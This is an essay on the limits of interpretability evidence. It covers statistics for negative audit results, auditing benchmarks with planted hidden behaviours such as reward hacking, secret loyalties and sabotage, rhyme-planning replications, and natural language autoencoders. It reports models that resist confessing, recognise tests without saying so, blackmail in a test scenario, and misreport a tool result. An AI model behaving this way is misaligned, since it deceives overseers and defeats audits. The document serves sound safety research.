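Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 have a hidden problem, so the prior probability of a problem is 20%. A search with a detection rate of 60% and no false alarms finds 120 of the 200 and misses 80. It also comes back clean for the 800 harmless models. Of the 880 clean results, 80 belong to models with a problem, so a clean search lowers the probability from 20% to about 9%. In symbols, with prior p and detection rate d:

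P(problem | clean search) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If the detection rate were 95%, the same clean result would lower the probability to about 1%. If it were 10%, the result would lower the probability only to 18%, which would offer little reassurance. Lindsey and colleagues place their own method closer to the second case. They write that if it found no problem in a model, that would probably justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

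False alarms make a clean result slightly weaker evidence that a model is harmless. If a search caught 60% of 200 harmful models but also flagged a quarter of 800 harmless ones, 80 of its 680 clean results would be wrong, or 12%, compared with 9% if it had raised no false alarms.

Repeating a failed search helps only if the second search can find what the first one missed. If a problem has a 20% chance of being present and a search would detect it 60% of the time, one failed search lowers that chance to about 9%, and a second, independent failure lowers it to about 4%. But if the first search missed the problem because the dictionary has no feature for it, a second search with the same dictionary will miss it too, and the probability stays at about 9%.

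The number of trials also limits what a negative result can rule out. Suppose a reliable deception detector detects no deception on 30 independent prompts. If the model deceived on 10% of such prompts, the chance of no detections would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out only rates above about 10%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 prompts. Thirty rewordings of the same prompt are not 30 independent trials, and may provide little more evidence than one prompt.

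### Measuring the detection rate

Nobody knows which ordinary models have hidden problems, so researchers measure detection rates by planting problems in models. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective, meaning that it exploited flaws in how its training scored answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

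Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The game also used a single model with a single objective, and people who have learned the answer can't play again. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) avoided this replay problem by giving the same model to AI agents. Researchers can run an agent many times with and without a tool to see whether the tool raises its average success.

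Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, by training it on either conversations that displayed the behaviour or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

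With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Success rose most, to 58.0%, when the agent also had a tool that used another model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because steered models often made false confessions that misled the agent.

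The detection rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. In a real search with these detection rates and no false alarms, finding nothing would lower a 20% prior probability that the behaviour is present to 11% for the easiest type and 16% for the hardest. An auditor doesn't know which type a new model resembles.

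An investigator can miss a behavior by failing to follow up a useful signal from inside the model. In models trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the autoencoders found features for the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. The detection rate therefore describes the whole procedure, including the investigator, and a team that changes any part of it should measure the rate again.

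These rates probably overstate how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a problem that emerges by itself. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it submitted ten guesses each time, of which only one had to be right. It could not report that a model was harmless, so AuditBench does not measure the rate of false alarms.

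In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models, which serve the same purpose as a null baseline. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, a procedure that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three 5% of the time, and two benign models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment. Treutlein and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to overt sabotage by current Claude models.

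A report of a negative result could read as follows, with invented numbers: "We examined the 40 features in our dictionary whose labels mention deception, on 200 prompts, and none was more active on false answers than on true ones. The same search found deception in 12 of 20 models where it had been planted (60%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 81%) and flagged none of 20 unmodified models. We have not tested the search on deception that nobody planted." Including these details in system cards would make their negative results easier to judge.

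### Counting the attempts

The ten guesses in AuditBench show why a report should say how many hypotheses the researchers tried. If each guess had a 5% chance of being right by luck and the guesses were independent, at least one of the ten would be right about 40% of the time. An auditor of a real model has no answer key to identify the right guess, so they would have to follow up all ten.

Attempts made while developing a method also belong in the report. In one AuditBench case study, sparse autoencoders raise the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues say that other tools did better on this model, with 14 or 15 successes. They also list this model among the 12 on which they had refined their tools, so the example may overstate how much autoencoders would help on a model they had not used for development.

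A long record of attempts makes a negative result stronger evidence. Smith and colleagues retrained their autoencoders from scratch on conversations, fine-tuned existing ones, reset some of the features and added the task's own prompts to the training data. Training on conversations helped, but the variants differed little and none matched the linear probe. These attempts give readers less reason to suspect that the autoencoders did worse because too little effort went into improving them.

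Researchers can also limit the problem by committing to labels and hypotheses before they run their tests. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped their features before measuring the effects of interventions, so the results could not influence the labels. They argue that their method revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but acknowledge that they did not preregister their hypotheses. They also report that they had wrongly expected the model to improvise its rhymes.

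### Where to record failures

Zhou, Huang and Li want genomics to follow the example of clinical trials, which must report adverse events as well as benefits. Their minimum for every study is to apply at least three methods, include random controls, choose the measure of success before looking at the explanations, and give results for all test samples. Researchers who show examples should say how they selected them. For laboratory experiments, they recommend choosing targets at random from across the range of scores, registering the choice beforehand, and publishing failures and inconclusive results too.

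The comparison with adverse events is a little loose. An adverse event is a harm that occurs during treatment, whereas an explanation that misses the binding site is closer to a treatment that didn't work. An unpublished trial may be a better parallel. Regulators and registries also back the reporting rules for trials, but Zhou, Huang and Li do not say who would enforce their own rules.

Many failures are too small to fill a paper. Lan and colleagues propose a platform where researchers could post negative results, partial results and replications at any time, with their code, for others to criticise or continue. They argue that this knowledge is currently scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers can't easily find it. Archives and journals for negative results already exist, but Lan and colleagues want continuing discussion attached to each claim.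 They also suggest recording which assumptions a claim depends on, so that when one fails, the platform lowers the claim's standing and alerts the people following it.

A platform like this would have to deal with failures caused by mistakes, such as a bug that makes a search find nothing. An unreviewed report of such a failure could discourage others from pursuing a good idea. Open code and comments would help, but only if enough people read them. Lan and colleagues concede that the platform depends on active users, and they have not yet recruited them.

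### Costs and rewards

How much work it takes to report a failure depends on the kind of failure. Counting the prompts on which a method gave no insight requires little more than a log. Simple baselines are often easy to run too, which is partly why Smith and colleagues recommend linear probes. Measuring a detection rate takes much more work. AuditBench compared 13 sets of tools by running each one 16 times on each of 56 models, a total of 11,648 investigations. The researchers had to train the models first, but they have released them, so other teams can skip the training if their method works on the same architecture.

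Lan and colleagues think the larger obstacle is the lack of reward. Checking small parts of existing papers brings little prestige, and researchers face deadlines for novel work. The platform would give people credit through a public portfolio of their reviews, replications and negative results. That would motivate them only if employers and funders valued the portfolio, which Lan and colleagues have not yet shown.

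Large negative studies can already earn credit. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* both appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. But Smith and colleagues released their results as informal notes because they did not think the results suited a paper. The notes still reached other researchers, but they came from a well-known team. A student with a similar failure would have less reason to write it up and fewer readers.

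When disclosure is voluntary, reporting failures can also put authors at a disadvantage. A paper that reports insight on a quarter of prompts may look weaker than one that shows the same number of successes and leaves out its failures, even if the second paper's true success rate is lower. A conference could remove this disadvantage by requiring every paper that presents case studies to state how many cases the researchers tried.

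## Saying how far a finding extends beyond the examples shown

A paper can report its failures without saying where else its finding holds. A mechanism that operates on one prompt may be absent on other prompts, in other kinds of text or other languages, in other models, in larger or smaller versions of the same model, or in a copy retrained from a different random start. A claim can go beyond its test in any of these ways, and this is easy to miss because it usually happens when a paper leaves out the words that would limit the claim.

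### A couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or settled on "rabbit" first and written towards it. The attribution graph suggested that it had planned the rhyme, because features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

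The researchers then suppressed those features and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the newline. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line to wording that led up to "habit". This matters because a plan should shape the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

So far the evidence concerns one couplet. In a broader test, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. That figure measures how often the intervention succeeded, not how often the model plans when nobody intervenes. The closest evidence on that is that the researchers found planned-word features in about half of the poems. A writer who says that Claude plans 70% of its rhymes has confused the two rates.

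Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and write that they suspect similar mechanisms elsewhere but cannot guarantee it. They go a little further in their section on poems, where they make a claim about frequency: the model "often" activates features for candidate rhymes in advance.

### Existence, frequency and generality

These three claims need different evidence, even though they sound like versions of one finding: "Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the rhyme in this couplet", "Claude 3.5 Haiku usually plans its rhymes in English couplets" and "Language models plan their rhymes".

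The sentence about one couplet is an existence claim, so a single case can support it if the case is tested thoroughly enough to rule out an accident. The case doesn't have to be typical. Researchers may even search a hundred prompts to find it, as long as their evidence is stronger than a score that one prompt in a hundred would reach by chance.

To claim that a model "usually" uses a mechanism, researchers need to name the population of prompts they mean, sample from it at random, and count the failures as well as the successes. They also need a test that can distinguish between a mechanism that is absent and one that their method missed. The search for planned-word features could not make that distinction.

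A claim about language models in general needs evidence from a varied set of models that the researchers chose without knowing the results. Models from one family share much of their design and training, so five sizes of one model are not five independent trials. The author also has to say whether the claim covers some, most or all models, since one clear exception refutes a claim about all of them.

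Everyday English obscures these distinctions. The Decoder's headline *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* fits either of the first two claims and omits the model's version.

### What ten prompts can support

Suppose researchers try ten prompts and find a mechanism in eight. The observed rate is 80%, but a different ten prompts might have given six or nine. A 95% confidence interval shows which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval, a common choice for small samples, is

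(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, this gives (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 49% to 94%. Eight successes in ten are therefore not quite enough to support "usually", even if it only means "more than half the time". With 80 successes in 100 prompts, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%.

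The calculation accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the researchers drew their prompts at random from the population that the claim names. An interval based on ten couplets drawn at random from a set of English couplets applies to that set, but not to sonnets or prose. The interval isn't valid for any wider population if the researchers picked the ten couplets because their attribution graphs looked clear.

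Lindsey and colleagues describe their 25 poems as a random sample, but their section on poems does not identify the collection they sampled from. If each poem is an independent trial, a 70% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 84%. It is also a little unclear what counted as a success, because one of the lines they print as a success ends in "hare", although the injected word was "rabbit".

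Repeated samples from one prompt are not independent either. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether changing a model's activations at the newline would change the rhyme. They used five pairs of opening lines and sampled 20 completions for each pair. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, changing the activations at the best layer produced the new rhyme in 63% of the 100 completions. Treating these as 100 independent trials gives an interval of 53% to 72%. But success ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, so Ma and Rui resampled whole pairs instead and got a wider interval, 48% to 78%. With only five pairs, even that may be too narrow. In another table they treat the 100 completions as independent, so the intervals there are probably too narrow as well.

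### Whether other models plan their rhymes

Four studies from 2026 examined the question in models that anyone can download. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions, which range from "universal" to "not recovered".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models (counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately) from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,050 opening lines in ten rhyme groups. They then steered each model at a single token from one rhyme group to another, for example from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain". Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the newline, where Claude's plan had appeared, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

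Maar and colleagues also tested whether the middle of a line prepares for its ending. They deleted the first line and the final rhyme, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models restored the right rhyme group more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude from these results and a similar question-answering test that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", which is a large claim to base on four model families and two main tasks.

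Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They replaced the activations at the newline, in all layers at once, with those from a line that called for a different rhyme. This switched 67% of completions to the new rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, but at most 7% in each of the other 13 models. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest model of every family, so in most of these models the information was present there but the completions did not depend on it.

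The two studies largely agree that the last word of the first line controls the rhyme in most models, and that the newline does so in very few. They differ over what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues count steering at the last word as evidence of planning. Ma and Rui say that a model that relies on that word is conditioning on it, much as a person might look back at the previous line when a rhyme is due. A claim such as "small models plan rhymes too" is therefore hard to assess without a definition of planning.

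Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter definition of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. (Ameisen also worked on the Claude study.) The model must have an internal representation that causes it to write the later word (forward planning) and also shapes the preceding words to make room for it (backward planning). They studied five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On easy sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model had features for "accountant" that pushed it to write "an" rather than "a".

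Couplets gave a weaker result. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, so there was some forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took a second line the model had written under steering and one it had written without, and removed the last word of each. With steering still on, the new rhyme was equally likely after both, so the model had not worded the steered line to lead up to it. Because the steering already favours the new rhyme, this test might miss a small contribution from the wording. It is also harder to pass than a test against chance, which may explain why Maar and colleagues found backward planning where Hanna and Ameisen mostly did not.

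In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) stayed closest to the original newline experiment and used four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He divided the finding into three claims that could fail separately: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there. Only the first claim held, and the effective position was usually the last token before the rhyme, where an intervention can directly influence the next word.

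Jacopin then stopped the prompt at the newline and let the models write the whole line. In one set of runs with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the steering did not redirect the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected "around" and ends with the poem's own rhyme.

These tests could have missed a plan in some other form, because Jacopin searched for features by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced them back from a finished line. He therefore ran a test on Gemma 2 2B that did not rely on features. He took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the newline's entire activation from one to the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain. The test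 could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. Jacopin reports that the newline plan was "not recovered" and presents this as a boundary condition, not a refutation. An earlier version of the paper stated as a finding that the models improvise, but he withdrew that wording after reviewers objected.

A failure to find newline planning in a small Gemma model counts against the claim that models in general plan at the newline, but it cannot refute the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 12B showed almost no effect at the newline in Ma and Rui's experiments, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B showed a clear one in those of Maar and colleagues. None of the four studies tested a current frontier model, and no one has independently checked the original result, because Claude's activations are not public.

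### A feature's strongest examples

Selection also affects feature names, because researchers usually base them on the strongest examples, which come from the extreme end of a feature's range.

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens. The 500 strongest activations are all on mentions of France, and the other 9,500 are on a mixture of other subjects. A researcher who reads the top 20 texts will see France every time, but the label "France" fits only 5% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The weaker activations may matter too. If the strong ones average 10 units and the weak ones 1, the weak ones still make up about two-thirds of the total activation (9,500 of 14,500 units).

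Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how convincing the top examples can be. Among questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about events on particular dates. In novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who looked at only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a clear and apparently well-supported label.

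To test whether patterns in a neuron's top examples were unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked two people to look for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without telling them whether a group contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups for neurons and 14% of the random groups. But they also found one in 82% of the groups for randomly chosen directions, so a clear pattern did not show that a neuron was special. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The researchers suggest that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space and that similar sentences lie close together there, so the furthest points in almost any direction resemble one another.

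That study had small samples and used one activation for each whole sentence, so its percentages may not carry over to sparse autoencoder features. The advice to test a label on several datasets still applies. Texts that look unrelated can also require the same computation. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that helps Claude add numbers ending in 6 and 9, and it was also active on astronomical tables and academic citations. In one citation, the model was predicting a year from a journal's volume number, which required that kind of sum. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Here, wider testing showed that the label was right and that the feature had more uses than the first prompts suggested.

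Researchers still use top examples in 2026. For their sentences about "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen accepted a feature as relevant to a planned word if it was active at the end of the prompt and either directly promoted the word or had the word in five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. When they set these features to zero, the model got worse at choosing "an". Multiplying the features by five made it better, while multiplying random features did not help. These interventions support the claim about the features' role in those sentences, but they don't show what else the features respond to.

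A description is fairer if it is based on texts drawn at random from every part of the feature's activation range, and from more than one dataset. Researchers could then write (the numbers here are invented): "We labelled this feature 'France' from its 20 strongest texts. We then checked 50 random texts from each quarter of its activation range. The label fitted 48 texts in the strongest quarter, 31 in the second, 12 in the third and 6 in the weakest."

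### Writing a scope statement

The project Mechanistic Validity has a rule for claims that go beyond their test. Under *Criterion V5 — Scope Honesty*, a verdict passes if it "does not silently generalize beyond the evidence scope". Its examples of overclaims include describing a finding in GPT-2 small as one about transformers, and a result from one random seed as "the model's circuit". The rhyme studies and related experiments show why each dimension needs a mention:

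| Dimension | A result that changed along it |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. |
| Input distribution | Jacopin's base models never rhymed on bare prompts but did so 78% of the time after introductory verse. |
| Language | In a task about opposites, 20 of 27 "multilingual" features in Claude were active in English, French and Chinese, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified attribution graphs. |
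| Model | Patching the newline changed the rhyme in 67% of lines in Gemma 3 27B and 2% in Llama 3.1 70B. |
| Model size | The same patch changed 67% of lines in Gemma 3 27B and none in Gemma 3 12B. |
| Training run | An intervention in Quirke's study of attention heads overrode an explicit instruction in one of three training runs of a small network. |

The criterion requires a statement with four parts: the model, the task and its prompts, the conditions of the evidence, and what the researchers have not tested. For the rhyme case, it could read:

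"We claim that this mechanism exists, not that it is typical. We studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, as it completed rhyming verse in English. We traced one couplet in detail and injected planned words into a random sample of 25 poems. We used one cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, and suppressed or injected features at the newline. The injected word ended the line in 70% of cases. We found planned-word features in about half of the poems we examined. We did not test other models, sizes or training runs, other languages, or planning in prose."

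The source of the 25 poems and the strength of the steering are still missing. Strength matters because the best setting in Jacopin's experiments ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the model and transcoder. The criterion's template includes the number of prompts but not how the researchers chose them, which a writer should also add.

To pass fully, a claim must also meet the project's other interpretive criteria, including ruling out alternative explanations. This makes "scope honesty" a slightly misleading name, since researchers could describe their scope perfectly and still fail because they haven't ruled out a rival explanation. The scope statement is useful whether or not the claim passes.

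A report can't list every untested condition, so it should list the ones where a reader would otherwise assume the finding holds. These depend on the claim's wording. A reader of "Claude plans its rhymes" may assume that it holds for other Claude models and other languages, so the list should include them.

### When a single case is enough

A researcher might object that these demands would discourage careful study of single cases, which is how many discoveries start. Tracing one couplet takes a lot of work, and a shallow survey of a thousand might never have revealed the features at the newline. Casper's complaint that hand-picked demonstrations favour methods with a good best case does not weaken this objection, because it concerns the value of a method rather than claims that something exists in a model.

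One good case can also settle a question. A single verified counterexample refutes the claim that a system trained to predict the next word can never prepare for a later one, however rare such cases are. In safety work, one confirmed case of a model pursuing a hidden goal would justify an investigation before anyone knew how common the problem was.

An existence claim depends entirely on one example, so that example needs stronger checks than each item in a survey would. Lindsey and colleagues checked theirs by moving the intervention from token to token, changing the planned word and examining the middle of the line. They also named an exact position and an exact effect, which gave other researchers something specific to test and allowed Jacopin to divide the finding into three claims.

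The sentence that people will repeat has to include the finding's scope. "In at least one couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme before writing the line" is longer than "Claude plans its rhymes", but none of the later results on other models contradicts it.

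## How laboratories qualify their claims in papers and system cards

Large AI laboratories qualify their interpretability claims by listing limitations, labelling unfinished work, checking findings with a second method and occasionally announcing that a research programme has changed direction. These practices began in research papers. Interpretability evidence now also appears in pre-release audits of models and incident investigations, where a reader may have to decide whether a model is safe to use.

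### Labels of maturity and changes of direction

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes short notes between its papers. *Circuits Updates* (August 2025) asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The same request appeared above Ayonrinde and Lindsey's note in *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) on the J++ lens, a tool that reads out concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. An earlier version averaged over many positions in the text, some of them very noisy. The new version mostly discards the groups of activations that give poor readouts.

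Ayonrinde and Lindsey write that the J++ lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning "more reliably" than two earlier lenses. They give no figures in the note, but they link to a longer post and to their code. Readers can judge how much weight to give the claim from the note's lab-meeting label, but they won't see that label if someone quotes only the sentence about reliability. Adding "in our preliminary tests" to the sentence would keep the claim qualified when it is quoted alone.

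A laboratory can qualify a whole line of work by changing direction. Google DeepMind's team announced such a change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026 with *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey (2026) wrote there that the team's main goal had been to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but that over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help safety teams immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research.

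One reason Lindsey gives is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites a growing need to explain incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets or tried to hide forbidden actions.

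These reasons concern what safety teams need, so readers can't infer much from them about how well the decomposition work was going. Google DeepMind's announcement was more informative on that point, because the team had already published the negative results behind it. A reader who relies on an older Anthropic finding about features shouldn't treat the 2026 update as either a retraction or a confirmation of it.

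### How natural language autoencoders work

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), one of Anthropic's newer tools, illustrates most of these practices. It describes an activation in ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presented the method. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only those passages and produces an estimate of the original activation.

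Copies of the model cannot do this without training, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model is "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.

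Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h, the reconstructor turns z into an estimate ĥ, and the verbalizer's reward is higher when the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² is smaller. The reconstructor trains at the same time, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting style. The reward does not require the description to be true or even readable.

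Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance their NLAs explained. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training, so 20% to 40% of the variance was still unexplained. The researchers first rescaled every activation to the same length, so this measure covers an activation's direction but not its size.

Better reconstruction did not go with better test performance across models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less well than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the text contained known information. The researchers warn that differences between the models make this hard to interpret. Test scores also sometimes rose only slightly within a training run. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score on one of the tests rose from 83% to 86%.

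The training data limit the scope. About 95% of the text resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. But an auditor mostly wants to read activations from the new model's conversations and agent tasks.

### Invented content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say in their introduction that NLA descriptions contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. The researchers call this confabulation, and they found that it happened at a substantial rate and that further training did not reduce it.

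Researchers tested the accuracy of NLA descriptions by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable statements and compare them with the original text. Statements about the general theme were right more often than those about names, quotations and other details. True statements were also more likely to recur when the NLA described neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise readers to look for repeated themes and distrust single details.

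They also deleted statements one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true statement worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which statements in a particular description were false.

All of these checks concern statements about the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not cover statements about the model's own reasoning, which nobody can look up in the text. The advice about repeated themes may also work for statements about reasoning, which are the ones a safety team wants, but the evidence for it comes from statements about the text, which are easier to check.

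The warm start raises a further doubt. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from altered versions of Claude's initial guesses. The NLAs partly resisted irrelevant statements and a slanted tone. But when every initial guess was implausible, 99.3% of the finished NLA's statements were implausible too, even though it reconstructed activations almost as accurately as an NLA with a plausible start.

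Suppose, for example, that the verbalizer always writes about ships when an activation concerns tax law. The reconstructor can learn to turn ships back into tax law, and the reconstruction score will be excellent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. That is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. These checks would not detect the substitution of ships for tax law, because the altered descriptions would still be about ships.

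The reconstruction score cannot show that a description is true. The better evidence is that NLAs with a plausible start improved on tests with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation, and that independent checks supported some of their descriptions.

Anthropic's public pages use simpler language. The subtitle of *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which presents the output as a translation. Anthropic's overview of the research refers to techniques for understanding a model's workings "in plain language", which make dishonest reasoning easier to detect. A reader who knew the paper's advice to treat individual factual statements with scepticism would understand both phrases differently.

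### How the Opus 4.6 findings were checked

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. The language of the answer appeared in the NLA descriptions well before the model began to use it, sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible cue. In one transcript, "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne in the prompt.

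The researchers suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched for such data and found it. This is the strongest check in the paper, because the description led to a prediction that could have proved false, about something outside the model. Retraining without the faulty pairs would test the causal claim more directly.

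In their second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to run code to compute a sum whose answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this explanation, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question and influenced the final answer more than the tool result did.

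The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was "registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive". The attribution graph supports the claim about the precomputed answer but doesn't test the claim about intent, which depends on the absence of deception from the descriptions of earlier tokens.

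Another result in the same paper makes such an absence weak evidence. In a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The NLA descriptions of tokens next to that remark did not mention the suspicion. If an NLA can miss a thought the model is writing down, it could also miss a plan a few tokens before a false report.

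Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did more to check the finding they call unverbalized evaluation awareness, where a model represents that it is in a test but doesn't say so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. They described 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any one description referred to a test. Since nobody can observe what the model believes, they changed conditions that should affect it:

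- They compared test transcripts with real use. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test. In internal coding sessions, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measured awareness moved the same way on all six evaluations in the main experiment.
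- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences could be noise.

Agreement between three different manipulations is good evidence that the measure tracks something related to recognising a test. The exact percentages are less reliable. The researchers treat the 4% from the coding sessions as an approximate noise level, but 2 out of 50 has a 95% interval of 1% to 13%, so an evaluation at 6% may not differ from ordinary use. Counting a response as aware after a single hit also magnifies small errors. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of responses would be flagged, at 50 descriptions per response (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

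Sampling 50 tokens can also miss relevant passages. If a passage takes up 1% of a response, all 50 tokens fall outside it 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). The researchers consider sampling a likely reason why the NLA found less awareness on the blackmail test than the model's own writing revealed. They recommend using the measure to compare conditions, and warn that a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They sample because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes covering every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

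They also disclosed weaker results. They repeated the carrot-and-rabbit couplet on Opus 4.6, edited the NLA description at the newline from "rabbit" to "mouse", and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. The rhyme changed about half the time. An appendix adds that replacing the activation directly with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer chosen from the earlier study. Readers who want to know whether the newline controls the rhyme in newer models need both the main text and the appendix.

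### Evidence from internals in safety documents

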